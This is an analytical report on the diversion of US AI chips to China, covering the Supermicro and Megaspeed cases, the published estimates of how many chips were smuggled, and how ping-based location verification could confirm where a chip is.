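In March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment involving far more money. The department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the server maker, which Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) identifies as Supermicro. The defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president; Steven Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

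Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its site in Taiwan, and from there they went to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of those servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

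The defendants allegedly filled the buyer's warehouses with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers to deceive Supermicro's compliance staff during an audit in August 2025. They reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers in preparation for the inspection. Allen cites a similar trick from 2024, when smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels could miss either trick, which is one reason for the interest in chips that can confirm their own location.

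Each defendant faces up to 20 years in prison on the main charge. Police arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was still a fugitive in March 2026. All three are presumed innocent. Liaw has left Supermicro's board. According to Converge Digest, the company has pointed out that it is not a defendant. If the indictment is right, one of Supermicro's founders helped deceive the company's compliance team.

A resale can also happen long after the original purchase, and without the goods crossing a border. According to Allen's industry sources, two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, legally bought American chipmaking machines after telling the suppliers that they would make only older types of chip. They didn't have enough customers to keep all the machines running, and by early 2025 they had sold some to SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker. The account rests on unnamed sources, but it shows the limits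 of checking a buyer only at the time of sale.

### Ordering chips from a foundry

A barred company that designs its own chips can also order them from a foundry through a front company. The foundry receives a design file and a customer's name, and may never learn who will use the finished chips.

Huawei got chips from TSMC in this way, although US rules had cut it off from the foundry in 2020. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Allen says TSMC made a "strategically significant quantity" of chips for Huawei through shell companies, and US officials told CSIS the total was more than two million dies.

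The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presents the rule partly as help for foundries and packaging companies that wanted clearer instructions. The rule's main effect is to reverse the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip, unless the designer is on an approved list or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, generally 30 billion. A front company can no longer get its order through just by describing the chip as harmless.

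Allen expected the rule to make it nearly impossible for Chinese AI companies to have TSMC make such chips, even through complicated chains of shell companies. The rule's effect depended on enforcement, and McGuire reports that the government did not fully enforce the restrictions. BIS reimposed them in November 2026.

### Chinese companies abroad

Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement for Chinese companies has also covered their subsidiaries abroad. In January 2025, BIS moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule. When it stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, exporters began asking whether the older requirement still applied. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere were meanwhile acquiring advanced chips, sometimes assuming that US controls didn't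 apply.

On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. Two days later, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement had applied all along. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that some Trump administration officials privately disagreed. BIS seems to have the better legal argument, since it had set aside only the new parts of the Diffusion Rule. But its silence left exporters unsure for about a year, and its guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators, until further notice, to keep using the chips they already had.

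Sellers also need a licence to supply controlled goods to foreign companies on BIS's Entity List. In September 2025, BIS extended this rule to companies at least half owned by listed firms. But according to the Federal Register (2025), BIS suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

### How Megaspeed became a big customer

Ownership rules work only if sellers can tell who the owner is. Identifying the owner is the central problem in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

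In November 2023, ownership of Megaspeed passed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, to a new company in Singapore, according to New York Times reporting that McGuire cites. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later. The transfer came about three weeks after the Commerce Department had tightened its rules to cover Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere. The timing is suspicious because having a Singaporean owner on paper meant that sellers to Megaspeed needed no licence, though nobody has yet proved that this was the purpose of the transfer.

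Megaspeed was an unusual customer for billions of dollars' worth of chips. McGuire notes that it had no customers and no experience running data centres at the time, and that it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to connect it to past Chinese state investment, though this does not prove that the state controls it now. By 2024 Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Reporters who visited its Singapore office in October 2025 saw no sign of activity.

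Much of the money came from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records, and the figures appear in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026). Bloomberg separately analysed customs records, and Dubitsky's *Nvidia* (2026), a blog post hostile to the company, repeats the totals.

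| Amount | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $13.3 billion | 110 contracts approved in 2024 and 2025, including deposits, loans and linked transactions | The News International, The Straits Times |
| At least $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 chips, that reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary | Dubitsky, from Bloomberg |
| $3.6 billion | Deposits from an Alibaba unit | Stanciuc |
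| $804 million | An order for Nvidia's GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker | Stanciuc |
| About $300 million | Cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries | The Straits Times |

These amounts overlap. The customs figure is a better guide to the value of the chips Megaspeed received than the largest amount, which does not measure that value. The customs figure works out to about $34,000 per chip, a plausible price for Nvidia's best products, and is nearly 140 times Megaspeed's total assets at the end of 2023.

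None of the figures shows that a chip went to China. Megaspeed could have broken the rules by sending chips there. Sellers could also have broken them even if the chips never left Malaysia, because they needed a licence for every advanced chip they supplied to Megaspeed if a Chinese parent controlled it. Renting chips in Malaysia to Alibaba was generally legal until the new rule of November 2026. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, and that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory with ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba called the report "groundless" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*).

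### The investigation

The best source for the early investigation is an official chronology that the Commerce and Justice Departments published on 17 November 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police also carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed that month and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

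Megaspeed reportedly went on receiving chips after June 2025. Nvidia's list stopped Nvidia's own sales, but Megaspeed could still buy from Nvidia's customers. McGuire suggests that Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate and previously a main supplier to Megaspeed, may have been one source.

What happened inside the government that summer is disputed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises press reports based on unnamed officials. According to these reports, Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS officials about the case in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. The officials declined to meet. Within hours after they forwarded the emails, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce paused its work later in 2025.

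The Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed inquiry because the Justice Department asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). This fits the official chronology, and prosecutors often want other agencies to stand aside during a criminal case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the pause alongside emails in a way that suggests Nvidia caused it, but the emails show only that Nvidia tried to talk to the investigators.

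Singapore's government asked the United States for help in September 2025, only three months after police from the two countries had inspected Megaspeed together, but says it received "limited information or assistance". No US charges had been made public by 1 December 2026.

### Jensen Huang's resignation, return and testimony

The case became a public scandal in November 2026, when news outlets reported that Jensen Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The relationship matters to the inquiry because she ran Megaspeed, an important customer, and US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 and that it is conducting its own investigation, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

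Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November. Global Rift's *The Man Nvidia Couldn't Let Go* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that he admitted the relationship and that US officials told Congress they had no evidence that Beijing had directed it. President Trump said he had "convinced" Nvidia's board to bring Huang back. The Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed at the time.

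On 1 December two House committees questioned Huang under oath for about 11 hours. In his prepared statement, he denied that Nvidia had broken export laws and said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He also said he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang confidential information. By the end of the day he had accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. This was a change in his position, though not an admission about Megaspeed. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) notes that he had previously expressed certainty that nobody was diverting the chips.

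The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made on the company or on Alice Huang, or why it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The committee's Republican majority chose these examples to embarrass Jensen Huang, but it also published the whole interview on 4 December (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026)). At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors. In his prepared remarks, Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold to companies that diverted chips and promised to "get to the bottom of" the affair (CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's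 opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026)).

### Did Nvidia have enough warning?

Nvidia's main defence is that the government never told it to stop supplying Megaspeed. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List or the subject of an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily and has kept the block in place.

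This is a good answer to the charge that Nvidia defied an order. It is less convincing on whether Nvidia ignored warning signs, since US rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities asked for Megaspeed records in late 2024 (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026)). Nvidia did not block Megaspeed until about half a year later. Although the request was not an accusation, it concerned a customer with little money of its own and no track record, so it should have prompted a closer look. Huang could not tell the House whether Nvidia had taken one.

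McGuire thinks the hearings pointed to "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia, whether or not investigators find that it knew what Megaspeed was doing. That seems fair on the evidence so far, though Nvidia may have internal records that help its case.

The government also faces questions about Megaspeed. If officials suspected the company from 2024 and never formally warned its main supplier, they failed to stop sales that they could have stopped with a letter. Meeks has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. Senator Tim Scott ordered Commerce to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, and Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Commerce says it followed the rules.

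### Why enforcement fell short

The Commerce and Justice Departments call their enforcement record "extremely strong". Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over chips worth billions of dollars, and the departments report an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties compared with the Biden years. But the penalties cover all export-control cases, and a few large settlements could account for much of the rise. It is also impossible to tell from the number of defendants how many smugglers were not caught.

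One common explanation for the failures is that BIS is too small. Allen told Congress that its resources were "grossly inadequate", and that it needed more skilled staff, more enforcement agents and better data analysis. The servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks of 2025 were worth more than two and a half times the agency's budget for that year. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS has typically carried out somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks a year worldwide, for every kind of controlled product.

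More money would help BIS find smugglers, but a shortage of inspectors does not explain its failure to act on Megaspeed. BIS had identified the company by 2024 and visited it by June 2025. Despite its suspicions, it failed to issue a formal warning or blacklist the company while other suppliers could still sell to it. The server case also suggests that the timing of checks matters as much as their number. The December 2025 inspection came about seven months after the largest known shipments, when the hardware was allegedly long gone.

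BIS relies heavily on companies to fill these gaps, even though those companies profit from the sales they are supposed to question. Supermicro audited its customer and allegedly found a warehouse full of fakes that Supermicro's own executives had arranged. Nvidia certified Megaspeed within days of an ownership change that should have raised questions. McGuire sees this as the risk of outsourcing enforcement to private companies, and wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre.

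A gap in the law also lets Chinese-owned companies buy advanced AI chips inside the United States without a licence. Export controls normally apply when goods leave the country, and the BIS guidance of May 2026 covers only destinations "outside the United States". Inspur, for example, is on the Entity List, but suppliers may sell to Aivres, its American affiliate.

Aivres would need a licence to send restricted chips to China, but until 19 November 2026 it generally did not need one to ship them to a company in Singapore that appeared to be Singaporean. Chips could go from an American supplier to a blacklisted company's affiliate, and then to a customer such as Megaspeed, without anyone applying to BIS. The November rule covers the second sale, because shipments to Singapore and Malaysia now require licences. The first sale, from the supplier to the affiliate, was still legal in early December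 2026.

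## How many chips have been smuggled?

The most detailed public estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. It comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling has gone unnoticed.

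Researchers usually give these totals in H100-equivalents, because smuggled chips differ greatly in computing power. An H100 counts as one, the older A100 as about a third, and the newer B200 as about 2.5. The unit is based only on peak speed at eight-bit arithmetic, so, like TPP, it ignores memory.

### Counting the allegations

Epoch AI first built a database of smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, mostly from indictments and newspaper investigations. It left out attempts it knew had failed. The allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

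| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia, a Singapore cloud company | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| All other cases | under 20,000 | under 20,000 |

The two largest cases make up almost 90% of the computing power, and no court has ruled on either. Hsu's guilty plea in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 chips, about 1% of the total.

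The Megaspeed entry is especially shaky. It comes from an audit in which Nvidia found only about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Chips that auditors can't find in Malaysia aren't necessarily in China. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

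Epoch AI's database could also be missing some very large shipments. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all the cases in the database combined. The report relies on two unnamed people who know her, and it is unclear how many of those chips were among Megaspeed's purchases.

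Feldgoise told Tavenner that the known schemes set a minimum for the total number of smuggled chips. Epoch AI rightly disagrees that the allegations alone establish a minimum, because some may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived. It still thinks the true total is almost certainly higher than the number alleged.

### Correcting for false and missed cases

Epoch AI next reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations. It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. It also applied a general discount, assuming that reports are typically about 80% accurate.

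A simplified version of the calculation takes the middle of each range. That leaves about 106,000 H100-equivalents from Supermicro, 55,000 from Megaspeed and 30,000 from everyone else. Taking 80% of the sum gives roughly 150,000 that were both detected and really smuggled. The remaining step is to divide by the share of all smuggling that has come to light:

total smuggled = 150,000 ÷ share detected.

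| Share detected | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Half | 300,000 |
| A quarter | 600,000 |
| A tenth | 1,500,000 |

The same evidence therefore supports totals that differ by a factor of five. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of smuggling has been discovered. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Its simulation, which repeatedly picked a random value for each uncertain quantity, produced a median total of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

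The guess that authorities detect a quarter of chip smuggling draws on studies of tax evasion, where they detect about 25% of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Epoch AI prefers these comparisons to drug smuggling because catching one chip smuggler can reveal years of earlier deals. Its choice is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chips.

Scaling up from so few cases could also overestimate the total. Dividing by a quarter assumes that for every dollar of known smuggling, three more go undetected. But if huge schemes are easier to spot than small ones, the undetected schemes are probably smaller. Removing Megaspeed altogether, as Nvidia's account would suggest, cuts the 600,000 in the table to about 440,000.

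### Counting sellers inside China

Epoch AI made a separate estimate based on sales within China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so many dealers advertise openly. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25 of them. The next month, The New York Times reported that one vendor's customers typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

Epoch AI's calculation multiplies the number of sellers by the average number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, with an average of between about 200 and 12,000 chips each. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Epoch AI also assumed that these sellers handle only about 82% of smuggled chips, because some buyers arrange their own smuggling. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000 smuggled chips for the year.

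The estimate for 2025 allowed for much bigger sellers during the US ban on the H20, because the Financial Times had reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. The median estimate for both years combined was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two methods should roughly agree, since every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Their estimates do overlap a great deal. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random results from each simulation, giving more weight to the one based on allegations. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the other method's 700,000, because both simulations occasionally produce very high totals that raise the averages.

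Averaging also narrowed the range. The lower end of the combined estimate, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either method's own estimate. That would be justified if the two methods had independent errors, but both rely on many of the same press reports and some of the same cases. The published range is therefore probably somewhat too narrow, especially at the lower end.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares the two countries' customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the price in the Supermicro case, the gap would equal roughly 100,000 chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing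 through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips. But a gap this large is consistent with billions of dollars of smuggling.

Public records of individual sales show far less. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, and smugglers often describe their goods as something else, so these figures are of little use for estimating the total.

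### The CNAS estimate and the figure of 450,000

Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for counting sellers from CNAS, which estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China during 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Grunewald and a co-author made the CNAS estimate. In October 2023, the two had estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, even if smugglers made a concerted effort.

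CNAS modelled two routes. In the first, many small sellers get chips through shell companies. In the second, a few cloud companies in South or Southeast Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips and divert at least 40% of them. CNAS thought there was only about a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes in 2024. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations resemble the second route, so if they are true, CNAS may have underestimated it, at least for 2025.

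CNAS also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per single-card listing, which implies a total of around 100,000. Some of the listings were probably fake, as CNAS acknowledges. CNAS says in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, which is too confident, because its model allows for a tenth of that number.

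Tavenner's introduction to CSET's interview with Feldgoise cites a larger estimate, that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but doesn't name the source. It is most likely Epoch AI, whose median estimate for those two years is 466,000 physical chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, has a numerically closer total of 452,000, but that is in H100-equivalents.

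Epoch AI's comparison gives the medians in both units, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | Period | Physical chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

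The figures of 450,000 chips and 660,000 H100-equivalents are probably the same estimate in different units. In 2024 the smuggled chips were mostly H100s and H200s, with some weaker A100s, so the number of chips was close to the number of H100-equivalents. In 2025, Epoch AI estimates, about half were Blackwell chips. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents and each other chip as one, the average is 1.75 per chip, close to the 1.7 in Epoch AI's results for that year.

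ChinaTalk reached 452,000 by adding its own 2025 estimate of 312,000 to CNAS's 140,000, counting each CNAS chip as a full H100. It had raised its 2025 estimate by 30%, from 240,000, after a single criminal case, the Supermicro indictment, became public. Because the three estimates share many assumptions, their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

### The smuggled share of China's computing power

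Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing power at the end of 2025. Its figures imply that legal imports and Chinese factories had supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so 660,000 smuggled ones would be about 35% of the total. The share would be about 20% at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and 57% at the top.

ChinaTalk's share is lower, partly because it estimates less smuggling and more domestic production. It counts 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese chipmakers, 460,000 from legal imports and 452,000 from smuggling, so smuggled chips provide a quarter of the computing power inside China. It also estimates that Chinese companies can use about a million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad. Including those lowers the smuggled share to 16%. CNAS considered only what China acquired in 2024, and its median estimates of the smuggled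 share were 10% of computing power for training AI models and 6% for running them.

"A third" is a fair summary of one study, but the central estimates for the end of 2025 range from a sixth to a third. Measuring in H100-equivalents also distorts the comparison. The H20 counts for little in this unit, although according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than the H100 for running finished models. The unit may also overstate Huawei's chips, which may perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. Smuggled chips come without Nvidia's technical support, which could make them harder to use in large groups.

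### What officials and Nvidia have said

No official US estimate of the total seems to be public. The Justice Department describes individual cases. In its Supermicro indictment, it alleges that most of the servers the Southeast Asian company ordered went to China, but it gives no precise number. At the December 2026 Senate hearing, Tim Scott spoke of "troubling reports" of diversion but gave no total (Hendrix). The House Select Committee on the CCP lists smuggling among its main findings, beside legal purchases and cloud access, but does not say in that list which supplies the most computing power.

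Nvidia has changed its position more than once. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion, although journalists had been documenting it for almost a year. According to Grunewald, he later said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee reports that in December 2026 he could not tell House committees the number sold or the revenue from those sales. Nvidia could help settle the Megaspeed question by publishing how many chips it found at each site.

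### Are the controls working?

A large smuggling estimate does not prove that export controls have failed, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 amounts to only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly what the American company xAI had at the time. CNAS wants much stricter enforcement but still thinks the controls significantly constrain Chinese companies.

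Stricter rules can increase smuggling. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase in 2025 to the H20 ban, which left Chinese companies without a legal source of Nvidia chips. Better enforcement can also make smuggling look worse, because each new indictment adds to the known cases.

Prices may be a better guide to how well the controls work. If smuggled chips cost twice as much as legal ones, a company with a fixed budget gets half as many. CNAS found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that the controls were weak. Epoch AI's data suggest a larger markup in some deals. One smuggler sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, roughly double what Epoch AI estimates the manufacturer would have charged.

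The most recent evidence is more encouraging for supporters of the controls. Morales (2026), in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*, reports that the November 2026 licence rules have disrupted the Southeast Asian route and that a chip shortage threatens to slow Chinese AI development. But the rules were less than three weeks old at the time, and smugglers were already looking for another route.

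## Can a regulator check where a chip is?

Estimates of smuggling vary so much partly because officials usually can't tell where a chip is once it is sold abroad. TimesLIVE (2025) reported that when the White House raised the idea of location checks in July 2025, it had not worked out how they would operate or what they would cost. CSET tried to answer both questions in September 2026. It found that location checks were possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help investigators find smugglers, but it warned of "significant shortcomings" that it thought others had neglected.

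### Five kinds of check

CSET compared five kinds of method. The weaknesses in the table are the most obvious ones.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site and examines the chips | Slow and expensive |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | Shows that the owner can get hold of a chip, but not where it normally runs |
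| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | The owner can stage the scene |
| Inventory tools | Software keeps a list of the equipment in a data centre | The operator controls the software and what goes into it |
| Geolocation | Satellite signals, network connections or signal timing indicate where the chip is | Depends on the type |

Each method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that an outsider can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to be useful, the owner can't easily fake it, and the check works more than once in a chip's life. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspection and one type of geolocation, ping-based location verification, currently meet all four conditions. The others are not secure enough, and some are also not verifiable or accurate enough.

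Video has become less trustworthy as AI has improved. A dishonest owner could use AI to generate a fake video feed, Avellar warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

GPS is an unreliable way to locate AI chips. They don't normally have GPS receivers, satellite signals are weak inside buildings, and a nearby transmitter can imitate satellite signals. Another type of geolocation uses the networks a chip connects to, but it is also unreliable because an owner can send traffic through a different country to disguise where it started.

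Physical inspection can also be fooled, if the allegations about dummy servers in the Supermicro case are true. An inspector who checked every chip's identity electronically would be much harder to deceive, since a dummy has no working chip to respond. Ping-based verification includes this check and can do it remotely.

### How a ping limits the distance

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a feasibility study from 2024, had already singled out signal timing as the most promising approach. It requires "landmark" servers, which are computers in known places that the regulator trusts. A check has four steps:

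1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock. The number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
2. The chip signs the challenge using a secret key stored inside it, and sends the signed reply back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature to confirm which chip sent it.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

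The last step relies on the speed of light. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond (a thousandth of a second), and the signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance in km = 200 × time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

For example, suppose that a landmark server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 km away, so it can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from Hong Kong would take at least 2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds.

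The result doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also within 800 km of Singapore. But export officials mainly need to know that it isn't in China. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, likewise told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that the method is a way to rule out places that are too far away.

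Radio signals and lasers travel through air or space at about 300 km per millisecond, which is faster than signals in fibre, and nothing can go faster than light in a vacuum. A cautious regulator would therefore use the higher speed. The limit for an 8-millisecond reply would then be 1,200 km, still less than half the distance to Hong Kong.

### What a smuggler can fake

A smuggler can easily make a reply arrive later, but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. Extra delay is little use to the smuggler, because it enlarges the area where the chip might be. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which argues for mandatory checks, points out that a delay large enough to put a hostile country within range would itself look suspicious.

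A slow reply can mean that a chip is far away, but a slow network can also delay replies from a chip that is where it should be. Repeating the check helps because congestion varies. If 99 replies take 30 milliseconds and one takes 8, the chip is still within 800 km, because a reply from further away could not have arrived that quickly.

Putting another computer in Malaysia to relay messages wouldn't help the smuggler either. It could receive the challenge quickly but would still have to forward it to the chip in China and wait for the signed reply.

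But if the computer in Malaysia had a copy of the chip's key, it could answer by itself. The landmark server would then get a quick reply with a valid signature and time it accurately, while the real chip was thousands of kilometres away. Protecting the key is therefore as important as measuring the delay. The key is hard to protect because the smuggler has the chip and can study it for as long as necessary.

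In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract a key. They suggest recognising chips instead by their hardware "fingerprints", the measurable differences between individual chips. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

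Those tests are encouraging, but export officials would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips. Even a 0.1% error rate would produce 100 mistakes in a fleet of 100,000. A fingerprint also has to stay recognisable as the chip ages and be impossible to imitate. For now, fingerprints look more like a possible second check than a replacement for keys.

A small reseller probably couldn't extract keys from thousands of chips, but a state-backed laboratory might. Tech Times has reported that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). So the method is probably better at catching ordinary commercial smuggling than government-backed operations. Most of the cases that prosecutors have described so far appear to be commercial.

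### How precise is it?

Each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the maximum distance. This delay arises because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment takes time to pass data on, and the chip takes time to sign the reply.

For example, suppose a chip is 100 km from the landmark server. A signal on a perfectly direct fibre would make the round trip in 1 millisecond. If the real cable is twice as long, the trip takes 2 milliseconds, and if the equipment and the signature add another 4, the server measures 6. The regulator can then conclude only that the chip is within 600 km. It could subtract a typical signing time, but this weakens the guarantee, because a smuggler with faster equipment could use the time saved to hide extra distance.

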